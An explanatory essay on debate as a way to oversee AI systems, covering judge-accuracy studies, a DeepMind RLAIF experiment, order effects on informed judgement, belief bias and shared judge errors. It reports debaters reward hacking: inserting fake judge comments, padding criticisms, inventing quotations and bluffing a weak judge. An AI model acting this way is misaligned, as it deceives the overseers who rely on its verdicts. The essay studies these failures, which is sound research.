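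Human judges also became more accurate after reading debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant instead, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

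The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct, but it finished almost nine points higher. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The study also tested whether reading a debate helped people with a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test didn't support a real effect.

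Model judges started from much higher accuracy and responded differently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. So we can't assume that a model will respond to a debate as the people it replaces would. This matters because, in the original proposal, a model judges most of the training games.

### Getting better at winning

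If debate leads towards truth, judges should become more accurate as debaters become better at winning. To test this, researchers need to measure judges' accuracy separately from debaters' skill at winning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines the two measures as follows.

- **Win rate** is the share of debates a debater wins against a different one when each defends both answers equally often.
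- **Judge accuracy** is the share of debates in which the right answer wins when a debater argues against a copy of itself.

A debater's win rate can rise without any improvement in judge accuracy. If training makes its lies and its true arguments more convincing by the same amount, it will beat weaker opponents more often, but the improvements will cancel out against a copy of itself. Judge accuracy rises only if the new skill helps the side with the right answer more than the other side.

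*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that in debates about stories the judges could not read, judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model preferred. This is a mild form of optimisation, because it only selects among arguments the model can already produce.

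*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* went further by training the model itself with a version of direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The researchers measured the model's skill by its win rate against versions saved at other points in training. The judge again saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote.

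They also trained the judge because, as Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved judge accuracy.

Training can improve a judge, but the judge's skill may not carry over to questions nobody can answer. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier project in which researchers trained a judge extensively on questions whose answers they knew. Developers can do the same, but testing the judge only on questions like those used in training can't show that the skill will carry over.

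Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gains seen when text was hidden from the judge hadn't carried over to tasks where the judge had similar information to the debaters. Elasky and colleagues point out that this suggests some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. A debater can get better at choosing quotations without getting better at explaining a difficult argument.

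*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result on questions that combine images and text. Models debated questions on which they disagreed, and the more accurate models won more often. On average, a model's win rate was close to its accuracy, roughly as expected with a reliable judge. But this compares different models, and a more capable model may be better at both finding answers and defending them. To test whether rewarding wins improves accuracy, researchers have to train a model on debate wins and then check its answers.

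### Training against a judge that can't change

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, did this with reinforcement learning. In RLAIF, an AI judge gives the reward that people would give in RLHF. *Reward hacking* means learning to exploit mistakes in the reward, here by getting the judge to approve wrong answers. The main experiment used hard competition-style maths problems.

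1. Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob reads her solution and criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether her answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest.

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that directly rewarded the model for answering correctly.

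| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems | What happened with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Bob's criticism raised the best accuracy by 2.1 points, 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The improvement is modest, and the researchers consider the steadiness more important. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

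The judge who read only Alice's solution became steadily less reliable. Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't learn to insert these comments, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

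Part of this difference may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so at any given step she had had less chance to learn how to exploit the judge. Slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate confidence in that comparison because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

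Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. The usual prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording. He behaved the same way when a different prompt told him to present the strongest evidence against her.

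In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Alice's reward was then a poor measure of whether her answers were right. A word limit fixed this, but it leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while Bob misled the judge with false criticisms.

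Debates with and without a word limit are different games, so the equilibrium that training aims for can depend on the rules. Better training won't help if the equilibrium of the chosen game rewards long-winded criticism. Researchers found the problem here because they could compare verdicts with an answer key. On questions without one, they might not notice that Bob was winning for the wrong reason.

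### A weaker judge and a harder job for the truth

The same team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

The judge stayed most reliable when Alice could rebut Bob's criticism, less reliable with the criticism alone, and least reliable with no criticism. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In early tests with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit.

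Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but they tested debaters that hadn't learned to exploit the judge. Rebuttals may matter more once the critic has learned to bluff. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice's rebuttals used bold and capital letters and accused Bob of various faults, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

It is also uncertain how much Bob needs to learn during training. In the DeepMind team's early tests, critics that didn't train alongside Alice were no better than no critic. But the paper cites another experiment that imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, and optimising the critic added little. The two results may not conflict, because choosing among samples puts less pressure on the judge than reinforcement learning does. An untrained critic might be good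 enough until Alice finds ways around it.

The researchers then tested whether Bob could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward him. He learned fairly well when he only had to say whether her answer was right, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. He could recognise many errors that he had trouble getting the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

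This is a problem for the central claim that a lie is harder to tell than to refute. In this experiment, the model could recognise many false answers, but the judge limited how much that ability helped. The task may have made judging harder, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob found a real mistake in her reasoning, her answer might still have been correct, and the judge would have had to solve the problem to know.

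Persuasive tricks also seem to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. Training with the answer key produced a large gap between performance on familiar and new problems, while training with a judge produced a much smaller gap in reward. The researchers suggest that the judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, Alice could learn a trick from a few questions and use it on the others.

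The incentive to win sometimes overrode an instruction to deceive. When told to give wrong answers, Alice did so at first but learned to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more often. Her accuracy eventually reached almost the same level as in ordinary debate training. But with the weaker judge, a Bob instructed to mislead went on inventing errors throughout training, because his false criticisms kept helping him win. The experiment didn't test a deceptive habit that a model has learned and has reasons to hide, which is harder to overcome than an instruction.

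### Whether the debaters had settled

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium, since both debaters may still be changing at the same pace. The DeepMind team therefore tested versions of Alice against versions of Bob from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. Later Alices did better against the same Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and later Bobs did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25%. After that, the team saw no consistent improvement on either side and no clear cycle.

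This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that natural-language debaters have reached an equilibrium, but it could miss the kind of forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared. If Alice is mostly honest and Bob gains nothing by searching her true answers for flaws, his skill at finding flaws can fade without affecting his win rate against Alices from the same period. To detect this, researchers would have to test Bobs from late in training against Alices from much earlier, or against Alices trained to lie well.

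The comparison also covers only opponents that training had already produced. An equilibrium requires that no other opponent would do much better, including one that uses arguments the model has never tried. Continuing to train Bob against a fixed, debate-trained Alice would be a stronger test. In the experiment that used the answer key to reward Bob, he faced an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and was rewarded for correct verdicts instead of wins, so it doesn't provide that test.

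The debaters may have reached equilibrium, but about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong. Training with the answer key left almost as many errors, so most of them probably came from problems the model couldn't solve. The researchers don't know why accuracy was 2.6 points lower with debate. Bob may have missed some of the remaining mistakes, or found them and failed to convince the judge.

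## Whether there is a fact about what an informed human would conclude

The hope is that if training reaches the equilibrium and both debaters play perfectly, the winning answer will match informed judgement, which is what the judge would conclude with all the relevant information and unlimited time to think. This assumes that judges would reach the same conclusion however they received the information, but some judges wouldn't.

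### A judge whose conclusion depends on the order

Suppose a judge can't decide between Bali and Alaska and hears two true arguments of equal strength. Argument A, for Bali, is worth +2 on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a probability of 50%. Argument B, for Alaska, is worth −2. A perfectly consistent judge would end at 0 whichever argument came first.

This judge has one weakness. Once they lean towards one side, they give arguments for the other side only half their weight.

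| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | Probability that Bali is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +2 | +2 − 1 = +1 | 73% |
| B, then A | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 27% |

In both rows the judge has heard the same true arguments, and no others remain. The phrase "what the judge would believe after all relevant information" fits 73% and 27% equally well, so it doesn't identify a single belief. Asking for the judge's opinion after each statement wouldn't reveal this problem, because in each row the judge picks a side immediately and keeps it.

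The speaking order also determines the result. Suppose Bob defends Bali with A, Alice defends Alaska with B, and each makes one statement. Whoever speaks first wins, although the other could not have said anything better, so the rule that sets the order also sets the destination. If the first speaker could pick either destination, either would win, so training would not favour one over the other. A judge who gives more weight to the latest argument would instead favour the last speaker.

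Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies for this kind of advantage. If both debaters write at the same time, the game is symmetrical, but the judge still has to read one statement first. A handicap of 1 point for the first speaker would bring both rows back to 0 and leave no winner. Running the debate twice, once in each order, gives each side one win, so the developers at least learn that the verdict depends on the order. For the second run, they would need another judge with the same weakness, or a fresh copy of a model judge, because the first judge would already have heard the arguments.

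Informed judgement is a single belief only if the judge's final belief, J(s), is the same for every order s in which the judge could hear all the relevant arguments. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. Nobody could test them all, but two orders that lead to opposite verdicts are enough to show that the condition fails.

One could reply that this judge is simply biased. The definition of informed judgement includes help in avoiding biases, and if someone persuades the judge to give both arguments their full weight, both orders end at 0. This reply is harder to defend when the arguments change what the judge cares about. Suppose A is a true and vivid account of evenings in a crowded Balinese town. A judge who reads it first starts to want company, and Alaska's empty valleys then sound lonely. A judge who reads about the valleys first starts to want quiet, and the town then sounds noisy.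 Neither has a false belief or has made a mistake in reasoning, and each is content with how their taste developed. We can't call either taste a bias without first deciding which one is really the judge's own.

Honest debaters therefore have some control over what an honest judge concludes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true arguments to make, how to frame them and in what order to present them.

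### The fully informed self

Philosophers have argued about a similar standard for what is good for a person. On *full-information accounts*, your good consists of what you would want if you knew everything relevant. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would make her unhappy, so it seems natural to ask what she would want if she knew.

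But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already concluded that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he objects that the limitations we remove by imagining full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, someone choosing between life as a monk and life as a politician would have to know what it is like to live each life to compare them fully. Part of what makes the monk's life good may be that he has never wanted power, and someone who has spent twenty years in politics can't experience that. If they live as a monk first, politics may seem vulgar in a way it wouldn't to an ordinary politician. The order matters for the same reason as in the holiday example, even without a debater.

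Having the person forget the first life before starting the second would not avoid this, because they would still have to remember both at the end to compare them, and by then they would be neither the monk nor the politician. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the everyday thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them all at once. But it may be impossible to have that information all at once when each option would change the person who evaluates it.

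Loeb (1995) criticised these accounts for taking a causal approach, and one of his objections concerned how a person receives information. The same facts about a famine might cause someone to want different things depending on whether they read a table or watch a film. An account that defines a person's good by what information causes them to want has to specify which presentation counts. This also matters in practice in a debate, because the debaters choose the presentation in order to win.

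*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) asks why we should trust the informed self even if we could identify it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and far more knowledge than any human, who wants to fill the universe with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The larger mind says the patterns probably aren't conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith except to say that it is a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies. He would agree with the larger mind if he went through the process that produced it, but that may not be a reason to trust it, because people also come to approve of the results of brainwashing.

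In another of his examples, which is closer to debate, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on them too. They think the novel would corrupt them, but after reading it they would think it had enlightened them. The two versions of the person disagree about whether "all relevant information" includes the novel.

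To tell insight from manipulation, Carlsmith considers distrusting any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. The first judge's persuasion in the holiday example fails this test, since speaking first worked equally well for Bali and Alaska. But the test isn't enough in general. People grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, which we don't usually call manipulation, and the novel passes the test because its effect depends on its content. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we decide to give them. We can't keep trying forever to approximate the person we would become, and at some point we have to choose what to value.

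### What remains of the standard

These objections are weaker for questions of fact. *Against Utilitarianism*, in discussing Sobel, quotes a distinction between responses that *track* a fact and responses that *constitute* one. If the question is whether a ferry runs on Sundays, a good judge's belief tracks something outside the judge. If hearing the arguments in a different order leads to a different belief, at least one of the two beliefs is wrong, and someone can go to the harbour on Sunday to find out which. On a full-information account of value, however, the informed person's wants constitute the answer, so there is nothing else to check them against.

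Many questions that people might debate combine matters of fact and value. Kovařík and Carey give the examples of solving equations, choosing a restaurant, comparing two immigration policies and playing a match of Go. It is easy to see who won a debate about the equations or the match. An immigration policy's effect on wages is a matter of fact, but how much those wages matter compared with the freedom to move is not, or at least nobody can check it in the same way.

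Another reply is that a useful standard doesn't have to settle every case. The word "bald" has borderline cases and still describes some heads correctly. Likewise, we could say that informed judgement favours Bali if the judge ends up favouring it in every order, and that it has no answer if the orders disagree. For the judge who halves opposing arguments, we can work out when this happens. If A has strength a and B has strength b, hearing B first leads to

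−b + a/2,

which favours Bali only if a is more than twice b. If A is worth 5 and B is worth 2, the judge gives Bali a probability of 98% after hearing A first and 62% after hearing B first. The confidence depends on the order, but the verdict doesn't. For this judge, order can reverse the verdict only when neither side's case is more than twice as strong as the other's.

I find this reply convincing for weaknesses that are small compared with the evidence. It helps less when an argument changes what the judge values, because then there may be no fixed strengths to compare.

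A debater could also argue that a question has no settled answer. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice might say Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. If he can't, the debate can end with the answer "it depends".

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell report a more basic objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing a person's errors needn't uncover a consistent set of opinions. Irving and Askell take this seriously, noting that moral judgement comes from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

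They recommend the same caution here as when people disagree with each other. The system can choose an action that is acceptable either way, or wait. They admit that this doesn't always work; for example, a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right. But they believe that inaction is usually safe in the long run, because it leaves people roughly where they would be without a powerful AI system.

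Caution is a good response to disagreement once someone has noticed it, but the judge who heard A first is 73% sure of Bali and has no reason to think anything is wrong. The system would have to try other orders or other judges to detect the disagreement. Waiting may also favour one side. In a dispute over whether to change an immigration policy, for example, doing nothing keeps the current one.

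Irving and Askell add that debate can make sense even for people without consistent values, since a conversation can persuade someone who relies on intuition and emotion. They don't claim to know that debate will work in such cases, and whether it does depends largely on what persuades people.

### Belief bias and the threshold

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than whether it follows. Many people would accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers.

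Irving and colleagues worry about debates in which Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's reply may rest on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge doubts. Suppose Alice recommends a hotel because of its ferry, but both debaters know the ferry company has closed. The judge took the ferry last year and finds this hard to believe. Bob must spend his turns proving the closure, which Alice never disputed, and the debate may end before he gets to the hotel.

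*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. It helps a judge who corrects their biases when someone points them out, because an opponent has a reason to point them out. But if a judge enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed, debate makes their judgments worse, because a debater who flatters those prejudices will win. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability.

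At equilibrium, debaters' incentives could create a threshold at which a small change in the judge's accuracy switches their answers from all true to all false. Suppose the best true answer beats the best false one 55% of the time. A debater free to choose will always give the true answer. If the judge is slightly worse, so that the true answer wins only 45% of the time, the debater will always give the false one. Training that stops short of equilibrium would make the switch less sharp because the incentive is small. Even with the better judge, lying against an honest opponent lowers a debater's chance of winning by only 5 points, from 50% to 45%.

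Irving and Askell call their threshold "only intuition" and don't know whether people are above or below it. The middle region could be wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even good judges fall below it on many of them.

If most people are below the threshold, developers might choose or train better judges. Irving and colleagues mention a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions matter too, since people can score higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and one experiment found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. Debaters would learn to use whatever affects the bias, which is good if reducing it is easier than increasing it and bad otherwise.

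Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges" for debate, and research on forecasting offers some encouragement. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters for at least a year. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

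Some biases can be detected without knowing the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 CVs with names that sounded either white or African American. The names affected how often employers replied to otherwise identical CVs, which showed bias without anyone needing to know which applicants deserved the job. Irving and Askell suggest testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce such an effect. Similarly, developers can test whether the order of arguments changes a verdict, even if they don't know which verdict is right.

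### Beliefs that people already hold

Debate's average effect on accuracy can hide its effect on people who start out wrong. In an invented example, 70 judges start with mostly accurate views about a vaccine and 30 with mostly inaccurate ones.

| Judges | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 with mostly accurate views | 80% | 95% |
| 30 with mostly inaccurate views | 30% | 25% |
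| All 100 | 65% | 74% |

Overall accuracy rises by 9 points, and a majority vote might improve as well. But the debate made the second group slightly less accurate, as expected from belief bias. If developers drew their judges from that group, debate would reward the wrong answers. A study of contested claims therefore has to record what judges believed beforehand and report the groups separately.

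The people who became more accurate after debates about little-known scientific and technological developments probably had no firm opinion beforehand. Their improvement is good evidence that an opponent helps when people are unsure, but weaker evidence about whether an opponent can change the minds of people who already have a firm opinion.

An AI system's ability to persuade people when nobody answers it doesn't settle the matter either. Imagine a system that moves people 20 points towards a false claim. If it also moves them 20 points towards the opposing true claim, two copies of it would roughly cancel out in a debate. If it moves them 24 points towards the true claim, the debate would favour the truth by 4. Debate depends on this difference, which could be large or zero for a very persuasive system. Replies also matter, because Bob can expose something Alice made up, and a trial with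 one speaker gives him no chance to do so. Such a trial can measure how much harm Alice could do if Bob missed her mistake, which is a good reason to care whether the debaters are evenly matched.

### Errors that judges share

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all misunderstand the question in the same way, a majority vote adds nothing. If eleven judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

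Irving and Askell describe such a misunderstanding in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. It happened in an informal debate about whether two classes of problems in computer science, P and BPP, are probably equal. The judge, a layperson who was present throughout, misunderstood the question and so chose the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript chose the honest side. Letting judges speak may have helped, but two debates on different questions can't establish that.

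Training makes shared errors more dangerous because debaters can learn to look for them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation similarly leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.

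1. Bob marks questions on which he wants to reject the human answer.
2. The marked questions may make up no more than a share ε of some agreed collection of questions.
3. Whenever the debate relies on a human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

For example, suppose the collection has 99 questions, each about whether a different paper supports a claim, and ε is 10%. Bob can then change nine answers. If people say that 66 papers support the claim, he can reduce this to 57, and Alice keeps her majority. If people say that 55 do, he can reduce it to 46, and she loses, even if all the human answers were right. When the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold despite errors on any share ε of the questions. The outcome is less clear when their ability is limited.

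The hard part is choosing the collection of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally face from the questions that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people answer 99% of a million ordinary questions correctly. Skilled debaters might steer every debate towards the 10,000 that people get wrong. People could then be wrong in every debate despite making few mistakes in ordinary life.

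A large collection also gives Bob too much power, as a reader pointed out with an example from computer science. With ε at 1%, Bob may mark 10,000 of the million questions. If he marks them after learning what the debate is about, as the reader assumed, and the debate depends on only 99 questions, he can mark all 99, and Alice can't win however good her argument is. Developers could instead use the questions that debates reach, which they can observe once they have trained the debaters. But they would still have to assume that people are usually right about those questions, and the questions may change whenever the debaters improve.

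There may be too many questions for Bob to list the ones he marks. Irving suggests copying Bob at the start, as in cross-examination. Whenever the debate reaches a human answer, the system asks this copy, Cliff, whether to reject it and then resets him, so he can't adjust his choices as the debate goes on. To check that he doesn't reject too many answers, the system asks him about a random sample. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

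The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. One reply was to give some of the questions to teams of experts with more time and compare the results, which would reveal mistakes that extra effort can correct but not mistakes the experts share. The other was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest error rate at which debate is still useful, but people may make mistakes more often than that.

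### Whether the judge rewards an answer to the question

Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that even an unbiased judge with a stable opinion might not award the win to the answer they believe. His argument concerns free-text debates judged by a human who cares about consequences.

1. Such a judge will ask which verdict would do the most good.
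2. When enough is at stake, this matters more to the judge than an instruction to choose the best answer.
3. Perfect debaters know things of enormous value, so a great deal is always at stake.
4. The most valuable thing a debater can fit into a short answer usually has nothing to do with the question.
5. The judge learns it whoever wins. But verdicts train the debaters, so the judge has a reason to reward useful information and get more of it.

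Alice and Bob debate the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and explains why rewarding his answer would be best for the world. The judge knows that Alice is right but chooses Bob. Bob could also have said "4", but in a short answer that would have taken space from something more valuable.

One reader replied that a judge can call "4" the correct answer and still use Bob's advice. Collman agreed. When another reader asked why the judge would then reward Bob, Collman gave the example of someone in a burning building who asks when to have lunch. Alice says the building is on fire, and Bob suggests one o'clock. A sensible judge will reward Alice, because they want to be warned about future fires too.

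The first reader also questioned whether this is a problem. He or she argued that rewarding answers that ignore the question is fine if it does good, and that a rational judge will refuse to reward them if it does harm, unless a debater has manipulated the judge. Collman answered that rewarding them will sometimes do good and sometimes do harm, and that people will find it hard to tell which. If a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question, doing so is no longer a clear sign that something has gone wrong. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't require the judge to make a mistake every time.

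A judge might also follow the rules now and ask for the valuable information later. Collman replies that delay can do harm, and that a skilled debater could persuade the judge of this. He accepts that the judge has a reason to keep the system answering questions, but thinks this supports rewarding direct answers only some of the time. He says we could rely on the system for answers only if we were confident that no convincing argument for a non-answer exists.

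That is a fair demand if we take optimal play literally. Collman is over 99% confident that the problem arises under optimal play, but only 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a simple solution and that developers can't safely ignore the problem in practice. How soon it would appear depends on how strongly the judge objects to breaking the rules and how much space the debaters have.

He considers several solutions. Developers could discard the winning answer whenever a human judges and show users only answers from debates with a model judge. But the human verdict would still train the debaters, so Bob's argument would still work. Developers could also look for a judge who follows rules on principle, but a debater might talk that person out of the principle, and we might not want someone so inflexible deciding whether to release dangerous information. The problem should be smaller in debates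 where the judge sees only one small step, because the judge may never see the case for breaking the rules.

Restricting answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list, removes most of the problem in practice, because Bob can't include a plan for saving the world in the answer "yes". But some questions rest on a misunderstanding, and the only safe answer is to point it out. For example, a user who asks which of two medicines to take with alcohol may need to hear "neither", so the list has to include that option.
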